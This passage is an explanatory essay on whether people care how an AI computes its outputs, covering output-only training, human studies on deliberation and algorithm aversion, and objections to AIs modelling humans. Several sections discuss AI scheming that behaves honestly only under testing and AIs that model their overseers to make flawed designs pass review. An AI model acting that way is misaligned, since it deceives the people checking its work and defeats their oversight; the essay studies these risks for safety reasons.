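# Human preferences about how an AI thinks, as distinct from what it produces

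## What is a preference about how an AI thinks?

People mostly judge an AI system by what it produces, such as whether an answer is right or a letter is fit to send. Some also care how the system reached its result, and would choose one system over another for that reason even if both gave the same result. Philosophers of mind have long argued over a related question, whether two things that behave alike can still differ mentally in ways that matter. This question has become practical now that engineers train systems whose inner workings nobody designed by hand.

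A clinic might use an AI assistant to remind patients of appointments. One patient gets a single sentence telling her that her blood test is on Tuesday at nine and that she should not eat beforehand. Three different assistants could have sent it. System A writes the sentence from the medical facts. System B builds a detailed model of the patient, including her worries, her habits and the things she tends to put off, tries forty framings on that model and keeps the most effective, which in this case is the plain sentence. System C reasons its way to the sentence in a form no one can read. In all three cases she receives the same message and turns up on Tuesday.

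Some notation helps to say what she might object to. The input *x* is everything that goes into a system, such as her medical record and the clinic's instructions. The output *f(x)* is everything that comes out, including the message and any other action, like storing a note in her file. The function *f* pairs every possible input with an output. The computation *c(x)* is the series of steps that leads from *x* to *f(x)*. Different computations can yield the same function. For example, one child might find 6 × 7 by repeated addition and another by remembering the times table.

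- An outcome preference depends only on the state of the world that results. If the patient just wants the blood test done, she is indifferent between any systems that get it done, whatever they say to her on the way.
- A behavioural preference depends on what a system says and does along the way, but not on how it computed it. She might want one reminder and not five, even if five would bring her in just as surely. Two systems with the same *f* are equally good by this standard.
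- A process preference depends on the computation each system performs, even when their outputs are identical. She has one if *f* is the same for A and B on every input and she still prefers A.

The systems have to match "on every input", not just on one message, because System B might find that a hint of alarm works better on the next patient and send that. Someone who dislikes B for this reason is worried about its other messages, which is a worry about *f*. We can test this by asking her to choose again, supposing that A and B would send the same message to every patient in every circumstance. If she no longer minds B, she was objecting to its outputs.

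The philosopher Ned Block defended the coherence of a very similar supposition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), though it may sound artificial. He imagined programmers who write down one sensible reply to everything a questioner could type first, then one reply to everything the questioner could type next, and so on through an hour of conversation. The machine only looks up its place in this tree and prints the next line. It converses as sensibly as a person would, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He roughly estimated that the stock of conversations would run to 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument needed the machine only to be logically possible. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.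 Their dispute is about what intelligence is, whereas a process preference requires only that *c* can vary while *f* stays the same, and that somebody cares about the difference.

### What the computation is, in a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, for which *c(x)* has a fairly concrete meaning. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable quantities called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function σ to the sums. The first layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x), the second computes h₂ = σ(W₂h₁), and so on until the last layer gives the output. After training, the weights W stay fixed, but the network computes new intermediate numbers h, called activations, for each input. A complete record of the activations is the closest thing there is to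 a transcript of the network's thinking, although the numbers are unlabelled.

Block's machine is hypothetical, but we can examine *f* and *c* side by side in real networks if they are small enough. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the finished picture displays the whole input-output function. One of the pictures is a skull. In one network, the skull's symmetry is visible in the internal representations and in how the picture responds when someone changes a weight. Conventional training on the same skull usually produces two separate pathways, one for each side of the face, but the picture doesn't reveal this difference.

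Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on an example, scores the output, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, and shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. It repeats this many times. For a language model, a network that produces text, the long first stage of training scores how well the model predicts the next word in existing writing. Later stages score whole answers. Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one widely used method was developed for tasks where a scoring rule is hard to write by hand, so developers score outputs with a model of human preferences instead.

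These are preferences about outputs, as the mechanics make plain. Steven Byrnes, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), describes the usual arrangement: the language model emits a string of text, and a second model takes that string and returns a number as the reward. The score is therefore some function R(*f(x)*), with *c* nowhere in it. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls rewards of this sort "behaviorist", and the plainer name for the practice is output-only training. (The alternative that Abram Demski describes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, process-level feedback, marks a way of thinking as good or bad without justifying the verdict by its consequences.)

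A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Developers use this by having the model write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The chain of thought is hard to classify as *f(x)* or *c(x)* because it is an output of the network and also a step towards the answer. The tidiest convention is to count only what the system finally sends or does as *f(x)*, and to treat the chain of thought as the part of *c(x)* that is written in words. That text may or may not reflect the activations that produce it. System C could therefore be unreadable either because it writes a chain of thought that means nothing to a human reader, or because it writes none and does all the work in its activations.

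### Caring about what happens along the way

Many preferences concern more than the final result but have nothing to do with computation. The clearest treatment is Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), which is about AI systems that let people switch them off. Byrnes separates preferences over future states from all other preferences. Someone with a preference over future states chooses between two courses of action based on the state of the world after the action is finished, usually long after. With any other kind of preference, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens in the meantime.

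His example, borrowed from an older argument about rationality, is a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, over and over. The customer is wasting money if he cares which pizza he ends up eating, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.

Control is a more important example for AI. The wish that humans will "remain" in control differs from the wish that they will "ultimately" end up in control. A plan that takes power away from people now and returns it much later satisfies the second wish but violates the first. A commenter on the essay objected that remaining in control means being in control at every future moment, so it is also about future states. Byrnes's distinction depends on timing. A person who cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has preferences over future states, as long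 as the period in which the plan unfolds plays no large part in the decision. The distinction blurs a little because the end state of the world contains records of how it came about, but a person who wants to stay in control of an AI next week does not want this for the sake of those records.

None of this is about how an AI thinks. A bystander could check who holds the off switch at noon without examining the AI's internals, and a lookup table like Block's could leave people in charge throughout. The refusals that *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls for are also behaviour. Much of the essay's hope for safety rests on motivations to reject "options for rogue behavior", which apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes. The motivation is internal, but people want it because it leads the AI to refuse.

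Other commenters on Byrnes's essay argued that being able to switch an AI off depends on what would happen if someone tried, and a history in which nobody tries contains no such event. A preference for this ability therefore concerns more than any single course of events, but it is still not about the computation. The function *f* already covers inputs that never arrive, including the press of the off button, so a preference about what the system would do is also a behavioural preference. Byrnes's "other kinds" of preference therefore include process preferences along with a great deal else.

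A category that broad creates its own problem. As Byrnes recounts, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, observed in 2018 that any behaviour perfectly satisfies some preference over entire histories of the universe. For any rule for acting, however senseless, one can define a utility U(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 when *a* is the action the rule prescribes after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the rule gets the maximum utility at every step. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, written in reply to Shah, restates the point with the example of a creature that only twitches and still maximises some utility function.

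Shah was arguing about what can be inferred about an AI from the bare fact that it is rational, but the same point applies to process preferences. A system's computation is part of the world's history, but "she cares about the history" doesn't adequately explain why the patient prefers A to B, because it would explain her preferring B to A equally well. A testable explanation has to name the feature of *c* she minds. Suppose it is the presence of a detailed model of her. Then she should be indifferent between A and a fourth system that computes quite differently but also lacks such a model, and she should still reject B even when its messages are beyond reproach. If she does neither, the explanation has named the wrong feature.

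### Instrumental and intrinsic reasons

People who do mind the process may mind it for what it could lead to, or for what it is.

Someone with an instrumental process preference cares about the computation as a sign or source of later harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies deception by AI systems, gives the standard example in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* Scheming means pretending to be cooperative while pursuing other aims. A model trained against scheming may behave honestly because it is honest, or because it has worked out that it is being tested and that honesty is to its advantage. The behaviour can look the same although the mechanisms are very different. Anyone would prefer the first model, because of what the second might do once it believes no one is checking.

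Strictly, that reason disappears if we hold *f* fixed on every input, because the second model would then behave identically even when unwatched. But observers see only a finite sample of outputs, so no one can guarantee that the models match everywhere. The process is evidence about the outputs they haven't seen, which is why this worry belongs with the others in practice.

Some instrumental reasons pass the strict test because the computation can cause harm other than through the system's present outputs. System B might keep its model of the patient in memory, where a thief could copy it. The clinic might also retrain its assistant next year. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), networks that represent each regularity once and keep independent factors apart, like the tidier of the two skull networks, retain more of what they know when they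 learn something new. Two assistants that match on every input today could therefore behave differently after the same update, which would give a buyer a practical reason to ask how they work inside.

A person with an intrinsic process preference objects to the process itself. Suppose the clinic deletes B's model of the patient once the message is sent, never retrains the system, and can guarantee that B's messages will always match A's. The patient may still dislike that B tested forty approaches on a model of her to see which one would move her. People feel much the same about a friend who reads their diary, even if the friend never acts on it. A patient can also have an intrinsic objection to System C if she thinks she is owed decisions about her care that a human could follow, even if following them would never catch a mistake.

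Learning how someone produced a result can change what people think of it, even when the result stays the same. Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people learn this, they no longer think Jones is a genius, though the moves are as good as before. Block was making a point about the concept of intelligence, not about what people want, and withdrawing admiration is not the same as preferring one system to another.

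Real objections usually mix the two kinds of reason. A patient who says she does not want to be "profiled" may be worried about data leaks, about pressure in some future message, or about the profiling itself, and she may never have had a reason to separate them. We can find out by taking away the possible harms one at a time and seeing whether she still minds.

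## Do people care how a decision was reached when the result is the same?

People care how others reach their decisions, at least when they judge each other. Two people can do the same thing with the same result, and observers will still think better of one because of how that person decided. It is harder to tell whether observers object to the deliberation itself or use it to predict what the person will do next. A strict test for a preference about process requires outputs that match on every input, but most experiments on this question match only a single act.

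### How people judge each other's deliberation

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people to read about two men who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, and Nate decides only after long deliberation. Readers who were told that both men handed the wallet in rated Justin's moral character higher than Nate's, while those who were told that both kept the money rated it lower. Readers also rated how certain each man was, giving Justin 6.17 out of 7 and Nate 2.33. Once the researchers accounted for this difference in certainty, the speed of the decision explained nothing more about the character ratings.

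In a second experiment, each of 553 students read one version of a story about Pamela, a struggling mother. Her wealthy employer, who has an unsettling interest in her son, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Depending on the version, she accepts or refuses, after either three seconds or three days. When she accepted, readers judged her more harshly for deciding quickly, by about half a standard deviation. When she refused, they judged her more kindly for deciding quickly, but this difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation and could have been due to chance (p = .09).

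Pamela does the same thing at either speed, so the outcome is constant within the story. But the students were rating her character, and their ratings followed the motives they read into her timing. A quick refusal suggested that she cared much more about her son than about the money. Critcher and colleagues compare a slow decision to a long tug-of-war, which suggests that the two sides are evenly matched. They explicitly reject the idea that people simply find some decision times more fitting than others. Their account makes it unlikely that people care about speed itself, but leaves open whether they object to mixed motives as such or because of what those motives might lead to.

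People care what a decision-maker is weighing as well as how long they take. Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something like money. In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director who could pay for a five-year-old boy's million-dollar liver transplant or spend the money on equipment and salaries. Some read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he found it very difficult and thought for a long time. Among those who learned that he saved the boy, outrage averaged 1.51 on a seven-point scale after the quick decision and 3.43 after the slow one. Their wish to punish him, for instance by dismissing him, was also stronger after the slow decision, averaging 3.13 compared with 1.66.

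Other participants read that Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and they were less outraged when he took a long time to decide than when he decided quickly (3.18 against 4.37). Long thought seemed respectful when he was choosing between two lives, but suspect when he was weighing a life against money. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference about the content of someone's thinking. Even so, the researchers suspected that when Robert turned down the money only after long thought, readers saw the rescue as a close call and feared he would choose the money next time, which nothing in the story ruled out.

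### Why it might pay to distrust people who calculate

That fear can be reasonable, according to a model in *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015). The paper starts from the observation that we like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a manuscript and are warier of one who first asks how long it is. The colleague who asks may still say yes this time, but has shown that the answer depends on how much work is involved.

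Their model is a repeated game. In each round, player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of that round's temptation to cheat, which is *c_low* with probability *p* and *c_high* otherwise. She can open the envelope before she decides whether to cooperate, or decide without looking. Player 2 sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, then continues or ends the relationship. If he continues, another round follows with probability *w*. Cooperating earns player 1 *a* each round, so a lasting relationship is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to her on average. Cheating earns her more in that round but hurts player 2 so badly that he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

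Suppose that *a* is 1 and *w* is 0.8, which makes the relationship worth 5. The temptation is 2 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the remaining day. A player who opens the envelope and finds 10 will take it, because staying honest is worth only 5. Player 2 can work this out, so he can't rely on anyone who looks. For a player who doesn't look, cheating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 on average. That is less than 5, so she cooperates every time. She has to believe that player 2 would leave if she looked, since otherwise she could check the envelope at no cost and cheat on the good days. In general, cooperation without looking is stable, and cooperation with looking is not, when

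*p* · *c_low* + (1 − *p*) · *c_high* ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*) < *c_high*.

This calculation can shape how people feel even if they never make it. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and under suitable conditions many of them settled on cooperating without looking. The researchers suggest that people learn or evolve a sense that looking is wrong. A preference that arose for instrumental reasons could therefore feel intrinsic to the person who has it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a related model in which an act can earn trust because it requires a sacrifice, even if it does no good to anyone.

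Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea with real decisions in two economic games. They measured calculation in one game by whether players chose to see the exact cost of cooperating, and in the other by how long players spent considering it. Players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could observe how they decided. Observers placed more trust in players who cooperated this way, and those players were in fact more trustworthy.

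This result is now in doubt. In its entry on *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. The attempt was part of a larger project, reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024). Social scientists bet on which of 41 online experiments would replicate, and the researchers then repeated the twelve rated most likely to, the twelve rated least likely to and two picked at random. Of these 26 experiments, 54% replicated, and effects averaged 45% of their original size.

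Jordan and colleagues made one claim about how people behave when watched and another about what observers conclude, so a single verdict of failure does not show which is wrong. The wallet experiment independently supports the claim about observers, but there is much less evidence that people avoid calculating in order to look trustworthy.

### How people judge machines

The question is harder to answer for machines because people start with beliefs about how a machine decides. Dietvorst and Bartels, in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect algorithms to maximise, that is, to pick whatever scores best on some measured outcome and ignore everything else. They asked 707 people about a health insurer's decisions. On a five-point scale, participants rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than a human employee to decide this way.

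Another 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave an insurer that let an algorithm make a decision. The average was 1.81 out of 5 when the algorithm decided who should receive advertisements, and 3.38 when it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People were more inclined to leave when they saw the decision as a moral one and when they thought maximising was the wrong way to make it. But a customer might leave because she fears that an algorithm that only counts costs would refuse a medicine an employee would approve, which is a preference about the outcome.

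Two further studies, with 201 and 405 participants, tried to remove that worry by telling people that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate and performed equally well. The decisions ranged from which group of customers a shop should greet to which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. People still leaned further towards the human when the decision carried more moral weight. The correlation between a decision's average moral weight and the average preference for the algorithm was −0.95 in one study and −0.92 in the other. These correlations are based on only six averages, though, and the correlation for a typical participant was around −0.5. Two decision-makers can also perform equally well overall and still rescue different people, so equal performance doesn't guarantee the same result.

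The final study by Dietvorst and Bartels varied the decision procedure separately from the kind of agent following it. They told 1,605 people that an insurer had a new employee or a new algorithm to make decisions about prescriptions, and told some of them that the company would train this decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits.

| New decision-maker | No mention of training | Trained to maximise |
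|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

*Average stated likelihood of leaving the insurer, from 1 to 5.*

The training made people more hostile to the employee by about half a standard deviation. It had less effect on their hostility to the algorithm, presumably because they already assumed that algorithms maximise. So part of people's apparent dislike of machines is dislike of a way of deciding, which they also dislike in humans. But the study did not hold outcomes constant, and an employee who considers only the numbers will turn down different patients.

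Studies of moral advice match the AI's output to the human's more closely. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies of 2,604 people by Simon Myers and Jim Everett. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted any adviser, human or AI, less for giving utilitarian advice, such as accepting harm to a few people for the greater good, and they expected AI to be more utilitarian. Participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with the AI more than with a human in future. That expectation could explain the lower trust even if participants had no intrinsic objection to how the AI thinks.

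Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* reports results that are harder to explain as a forecast. Across twelve preregistered experiments with 6,971 people, participants appreciated an AI more when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral ones with the same structure. The effect appeared in trolley problems, where saving several people means sacrificing one, and in ordinary decisions about dividing resources. It disappeared when the slower decision was not moral or involved no trade-off. This resembles the reaction to Robert and the two dying boys, where long thought seemed fitting.

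The preference for slower decisions depended little on the consequences and persisted even when slowness led to worse results. Yang attributes it mainly to people overextending their intuitions about good moral decision-makers, rather than to specific beliefs about the AI's mind or the quality of its decisions. If that is right, these participants were not predicting what the AI would do. However, they were judging its speed, which is only an outward sign of what it computes.

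An artificial delay can make an AI's answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with the same language model, and delayed the start of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, against 6.09 and 6.11 for the longer waits. Trust in the information did not differ reliably across the three delays. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

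The model wrote its answers live, so the texts were not identical, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the slower groups got better ones. The systematic difference was the wait, which the researchers' software added. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people took an image generator's longer rendering time to mean that it was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical images more highly after longer waits. People in these studies valued what they took to be thought, so a developer could satisfy them just by adding a delay.

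A change of description can have a similar effect. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four people unless someone diverts it towards one. When a repair robot faced the choice, 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train, the same share as for a human repairman. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share fell to 61.8%. The act and the deaths were the same, and the added sentence didn't describe how the robot computes. Participants were reacting to a fact they could have assumed all along, since every robot has a designer. Surveys of process preferences will be similarly sensitive to which part of the process the question brings to mind.

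Beliefs about motive can also work in a machine's favour. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes a study of 302 people, who were more willing to have an AI check compliance with moral rules than make moral decisions (average preference for AI 46.89 against 34.47). When explaining their answers, 35% of those who considered the checking role mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered the deciding role. The two roles produce different results, so the study doesn't test preferences about process, but it does suggest that people consider whether a competing motive might win when they judge machines, as they do with Pamela.

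### Are these preferences rules of thumb about trust?

Most of these findings fit the explanation that people dislike certain ways of deciding because, among humans, those ways tend to be signs that someone will let you down. People might make this prediction each time, or they might follow a habit that they or their ancestors picked up because it usually predicts well. Different results would refute each version.

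If people care how an AI reaches decisions only because it helps them predict what the AI will do, their preference should disappear once its future outputs are fixed. Suppose the clinic's Systems A and B have already written every message they will ever send, the two sets are identical, and the clinic has deleted both systems. The patient only has to choose whose set she receives. If she understands all this and would still pay a little to get A's, her preference can't come from expecting the two systems to send different messages.

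The envelope game suggests another test. If the largest temptation in the example were 4 instead of 10, a player who looked would still cooperate, since the relationship is worth 5. Observers who know this should stop minding whether she looks if they only care about predicting what she will do. Yang found that people prefer a slow AI even when slowness does harm, which already makes it doubtful that prediction fully explains why people care how a decision is reached.

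The habit version fits that finding, and would fit the patient's choice too, because habits persist where they no longer help. This makes it much harder to refute. But it does predict *which* processes people will dislike, since a habit learned from dealing with people should respond to signs of unreliability in people. The habit version would be weakened if many people strongly objected to a feature of machine thinking that, in humans, is unrelated to reliability or is a sign of good faith. If the habit is learned, it would also be weakened if people objected just as strongly after years of dealing with a machine that had the disliked feature but was always reliable. None of the experiments above tested for either.

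Even if the habit version is true, the preference is still real. People probably enjoy sugar because it once helped their ancestors find calories, but someone who wants a biscuit does not want it for the calories. Likewise, a patient who would pay for A's identical messages has an intrinsic process preference, wherever it came from. The experiments make it likely that such people exist, and Robert's critics and Yang's participants are the best candidates. But none of the experiments here has shown this by the strict test, and the evidence for trust as a motive is much stronger.

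### What developers ask of a model's reasoning

AI companies have also written down preferences about how their models reason. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. Under the constitution, the reasoning Claude writes before an answer may be exploratory, but it should lead continuously into the answer and reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. A model that made up its rationale would fall short of this even if all its answers were the same. Anthropic also asks Claude to be open about its reasoning with the people it answers to, which suggests that much of the motive is practical, since people can correct a model more easily if they can see why it acts.

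OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, is mostly about what a model says and does. The February 2025 version describes a hidden chain of thought, which users see at most in summary. One reason it gives for hiding this text is that a model may consider answers there that the rules forbid it to give. By contrast, people who read about Robert held his long deliberation against him even when he saved the child.

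## Why might people not want an AI to model them in detail?

A human model is the part of an AI system that represents and predicts what a person thinks, wants or will do. The clinic's System B has a detailed model of the patient and tries forty framings on it before sending her one plain sentence. She might object because the model could itself be someone who suffers, because it shows how to manipulate her, because it weakens the checks that people run on the AI, or because modelling her so closely wrongs her. These objections call for different restrictions, so a rule that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

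### A model that is itself a person

An AI that tries to predict people as accurately as it can may create models that are themselves people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) compares this to astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers did much better by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. Similarly, the most accurate way to predict a human may be to run a simulation of one. If someone asked a simulation of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reason that he does.

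*Mindcrime*, an AI safety page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that the harm arises if the model is a person, whether or not it is the same person as its subject. An AI might also run many models of each human and delete each one when its predictions fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about psychology and then quickly destroys them.

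Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a computer running the right processes could be conscious, and that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. If System B's model of the patient were conscious, forty trials would produce very roughly forty times as much experience as one, and nothing in the message she receives would reveal it. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that regulators may need to restrict harms that happen "entirely within the private thought of AIs". This objection therefore applies even if A and B would send the same messages on every input.

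It is much less clear when a model becomes detailed enough to matter. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation, which would rule out a list of the patient's habits. Arbital also allows that an advanced AI might never simulate a specific human, because it could be more efficient to spread probabilities over many possible humans. Yudkowsky replies that the abstract parts of a model are still part of the computation and interact with the rest of it, and that nobody knows whether abstraction prevents consciousness.

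He proposes a test that avoids having to settle what consciousness is. A nonperson predicate *N* takes a program *p* and returns 0 or 1. It must return 1 if *p* is a person, and it may return either value if *p* is not. An AI may run *p* only if *N*(*p*) = 0, so wrongly returning 1 makes the AI somewhat less useful, but wrongly returning 0 could lead to a person's death. A test that always returns 1 is perfectly safe but useless, because a useful test has to return 0 for some complicated programs, including ones that predict humans fairly well.

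Yudkowsky had no such test, and Arbital gives several reasons to expect one to be hard to find. Approving a whole category of programs is risky, because even a simulation of gravity could contain bodies arranged into a computer that runs a person, if it were large enough. Banning particular ways of modelling people is also risky, because the next most accurate model may be a person in a form the ban doesn't cover. The test must also avoid creating a person, so it can't rely on running the program and asking whether it feels conscious. If the program is a person, running it has already created one.

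This objection applies to any computation that amounts to a person, whoever it resembles. The patient's consent to being modeled by System B would not remove it, because she would not be the one harmed. But the objection does not apply to a crude model, even if the clinic uses it cynically. It is also hard to explain as a rule of thumb about trust that people learned from dealing with each other, because nobody has had a colleague whose planning might create and destroy people.

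### Knowing where people are weak

System B has learned that the patient worries and puts things off. It can use the same information to write her a gentle reminder or to frighten her into a test she doesn't need.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argue that modelling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space". They reason that engineers make mistakes, so the system they build is usually a slight variant of the one they intended. How it goes wrong depends on what it knows. If a program knows only about bridges, its errors produce bad bridges, but a program with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does.

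Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong, so that the AI pursues the opposite of its intended goal. The mistake matters far less if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to give people what they care about. They also worry that an AI that accurately represents what people value, and acts to protect it, gives a blackmailer something to threaten.

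One concern is that a system which models people is likely to slide into manipulating them. In a public discussion with Rohin Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant put more weight on the difficulty of oversight. He thought an overseer who looks inside a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he was much less hopeful about telling whether a system models people to help them or to deceive them. On this view, a ban on human models is useful because an inspector has some chance of detecting violations.

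Under this objection, an AI should not know people's fears, blind spots or likely reactions, even as general facts about people that fall far short of simulating anyone. The clinic's assistant could still know the patient's blood type. The objection is also purely instrumental, so it would no longer apply if it were certain that System B would never manipulate anyone.

### Checks that a system has learned to pass

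Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its owners first run it on invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Should the owners build what it proposes for the real city?

Suppose an AI is designing a transport system. Its owners want a good design, but they can only test whether a design looks good to them. The reliability of that test depends partly on whether the AI models people. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about its judges, it can do little to make a bad design look good except improve it. If it also models what people approve of, it can make the design look better without improving it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes her marks a worse measure of what she knows.

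Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Let *g* be the share of designs that are good, *a* the share of good designs that look good, and *b* the share of bad designs that look good. The chance that a good-looking design really is good is

*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose an AI that doesn't model its judges produces 1,000 designs, half of them good, and the judges approve the ones that look good. If 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones look good, the judges approve 450 good designs and 50 bad ones, so 90% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose an AI that models its judges raises those rates to 95% and 80%. The judges approve 475 good designs and 400 bad ones, so only about 54% of the approved designs are good, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. But because they now approve 875 designs instead of 500, they may think the AI has improved.

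Knowing what people want should also make more of the AI's designs good. But in this example, the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to about 88% before an approved design was as likely to be good as it was without the human model. Even then, checking would only raise the owners' confidence from 88% to 90%. They would be relying almost entirely on the AI, which is a poor position if they were inspecting its designs because they didn't yet trust it.

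Even if an AI has no model of its human judges, their check on its designs isn't fully independent. When they reject a strange design, engineers adjust the AI, and over many rounds this favours versions whose faults the judges miss. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but expect the effect to be weaker, because this selection happens only once per round, whereas an AI with a model of its judges can favour designs whose faults they would miss throughout its search.

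Read narrowly, this objection applies only to models of the people who check the AI's work. The transit AI could predict where passengers will want to go, as long as it knew nothing about what impresses the planning committee. If a nurse reviews the clinic's messages, the objection applies to System B's model of the nurse but not to its model of the patient. In practice, this distinction is hard to maintain, because much of what is true of passengers is also true of committee members.

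### Does close modelling wrong a person?

The patient may still feel that System B has no business knowing her so well, even if its model of her is not conscious, will never be misused and doesn't interfere with anyone's checks. One defense of this feeling is that such knowledge can threaten her autonomy. An ordinary request leaves her free to refuse. But if the sender knows her mind well enough to find the one wording she won't refuse, the sender has made part of the decision for her, even if the wording is polite and true.

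People usually protect their privacy by choosing whom to tell about themselves, but this works less well against a system that can infer a lot from the little they share. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that language models can infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. The paper also describes a craze in April 2025, when people uploaded pictures of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT without typing in an address, and it quickly and often correctly named the place.

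The philosopher Rima Basu defends a stronger claim, that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the believer never acts on it. In one of her examples, a woman at an exclusive club sees a well-dressed Black man and assumes he is on the staff, because almost all the other Black men there are. The statistics support the woman's guess, but Basu thinks she owes him better than to see him that way. System B might similarly conclude from the patient's age and postcode that she is unreliable. Basu's argument applies only if an AI's internal numbers count as a belief. If they don't, the patient's complaint may have to be against the clinic, for treating her as something to predict.

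The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people far more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it. In 2019 they proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would still allow detailed models of people but require companies to justify high-risk inferences before drawing them. A company would have to show why the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference was relevant to the decision, and that the method was reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

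Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer breaks the rule by making the inference, whatever she does with it. This resembles a preference about how an AI thinks, written into law, although the Act's stated reasons are largely practical: the technology is unreliable, it can lead to discrimination, and workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it would not cover a chatbot that infers from a worker's typed words that she is angry.

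How much people mind probably depends on who is doing the modelling and why. Villagers have often lived with neighbours who knew nearly everything about them, and some were content while others moved to the city to escape it. Someone who asks an AI for help with an addiction may want it to understand her weaknesses in detail. Permission therefore matters a great deal to this objection, though it would be no defence against mind crime. Direct evidence is only starting to appear. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asks people about inferences drawn from their own chat histories. It notes that earlier research had shown such inferences to be possible, useful and a privacy concern, but had not shown how users judge them.

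### An AI limited to approved models of people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that would meet several of these objections. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie is one that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside the head. Byrnes uses "behaviorist" differently, for rewards that ignore what happens inside the AI. A behaviorist genie could still be extremely good with materials and machines, and its designers hope that this would be enough to make it valuable.

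Arbital outlines two ways to build one. In the more ambitious design, the AI notices whenever a problem it is working on is turning into a problem about minds, and switches to an approved model. This would require:

- a nonperson predicate that can screen every hypothesis the AI considers, along with every subprogram it writes and every change it makes to itself;
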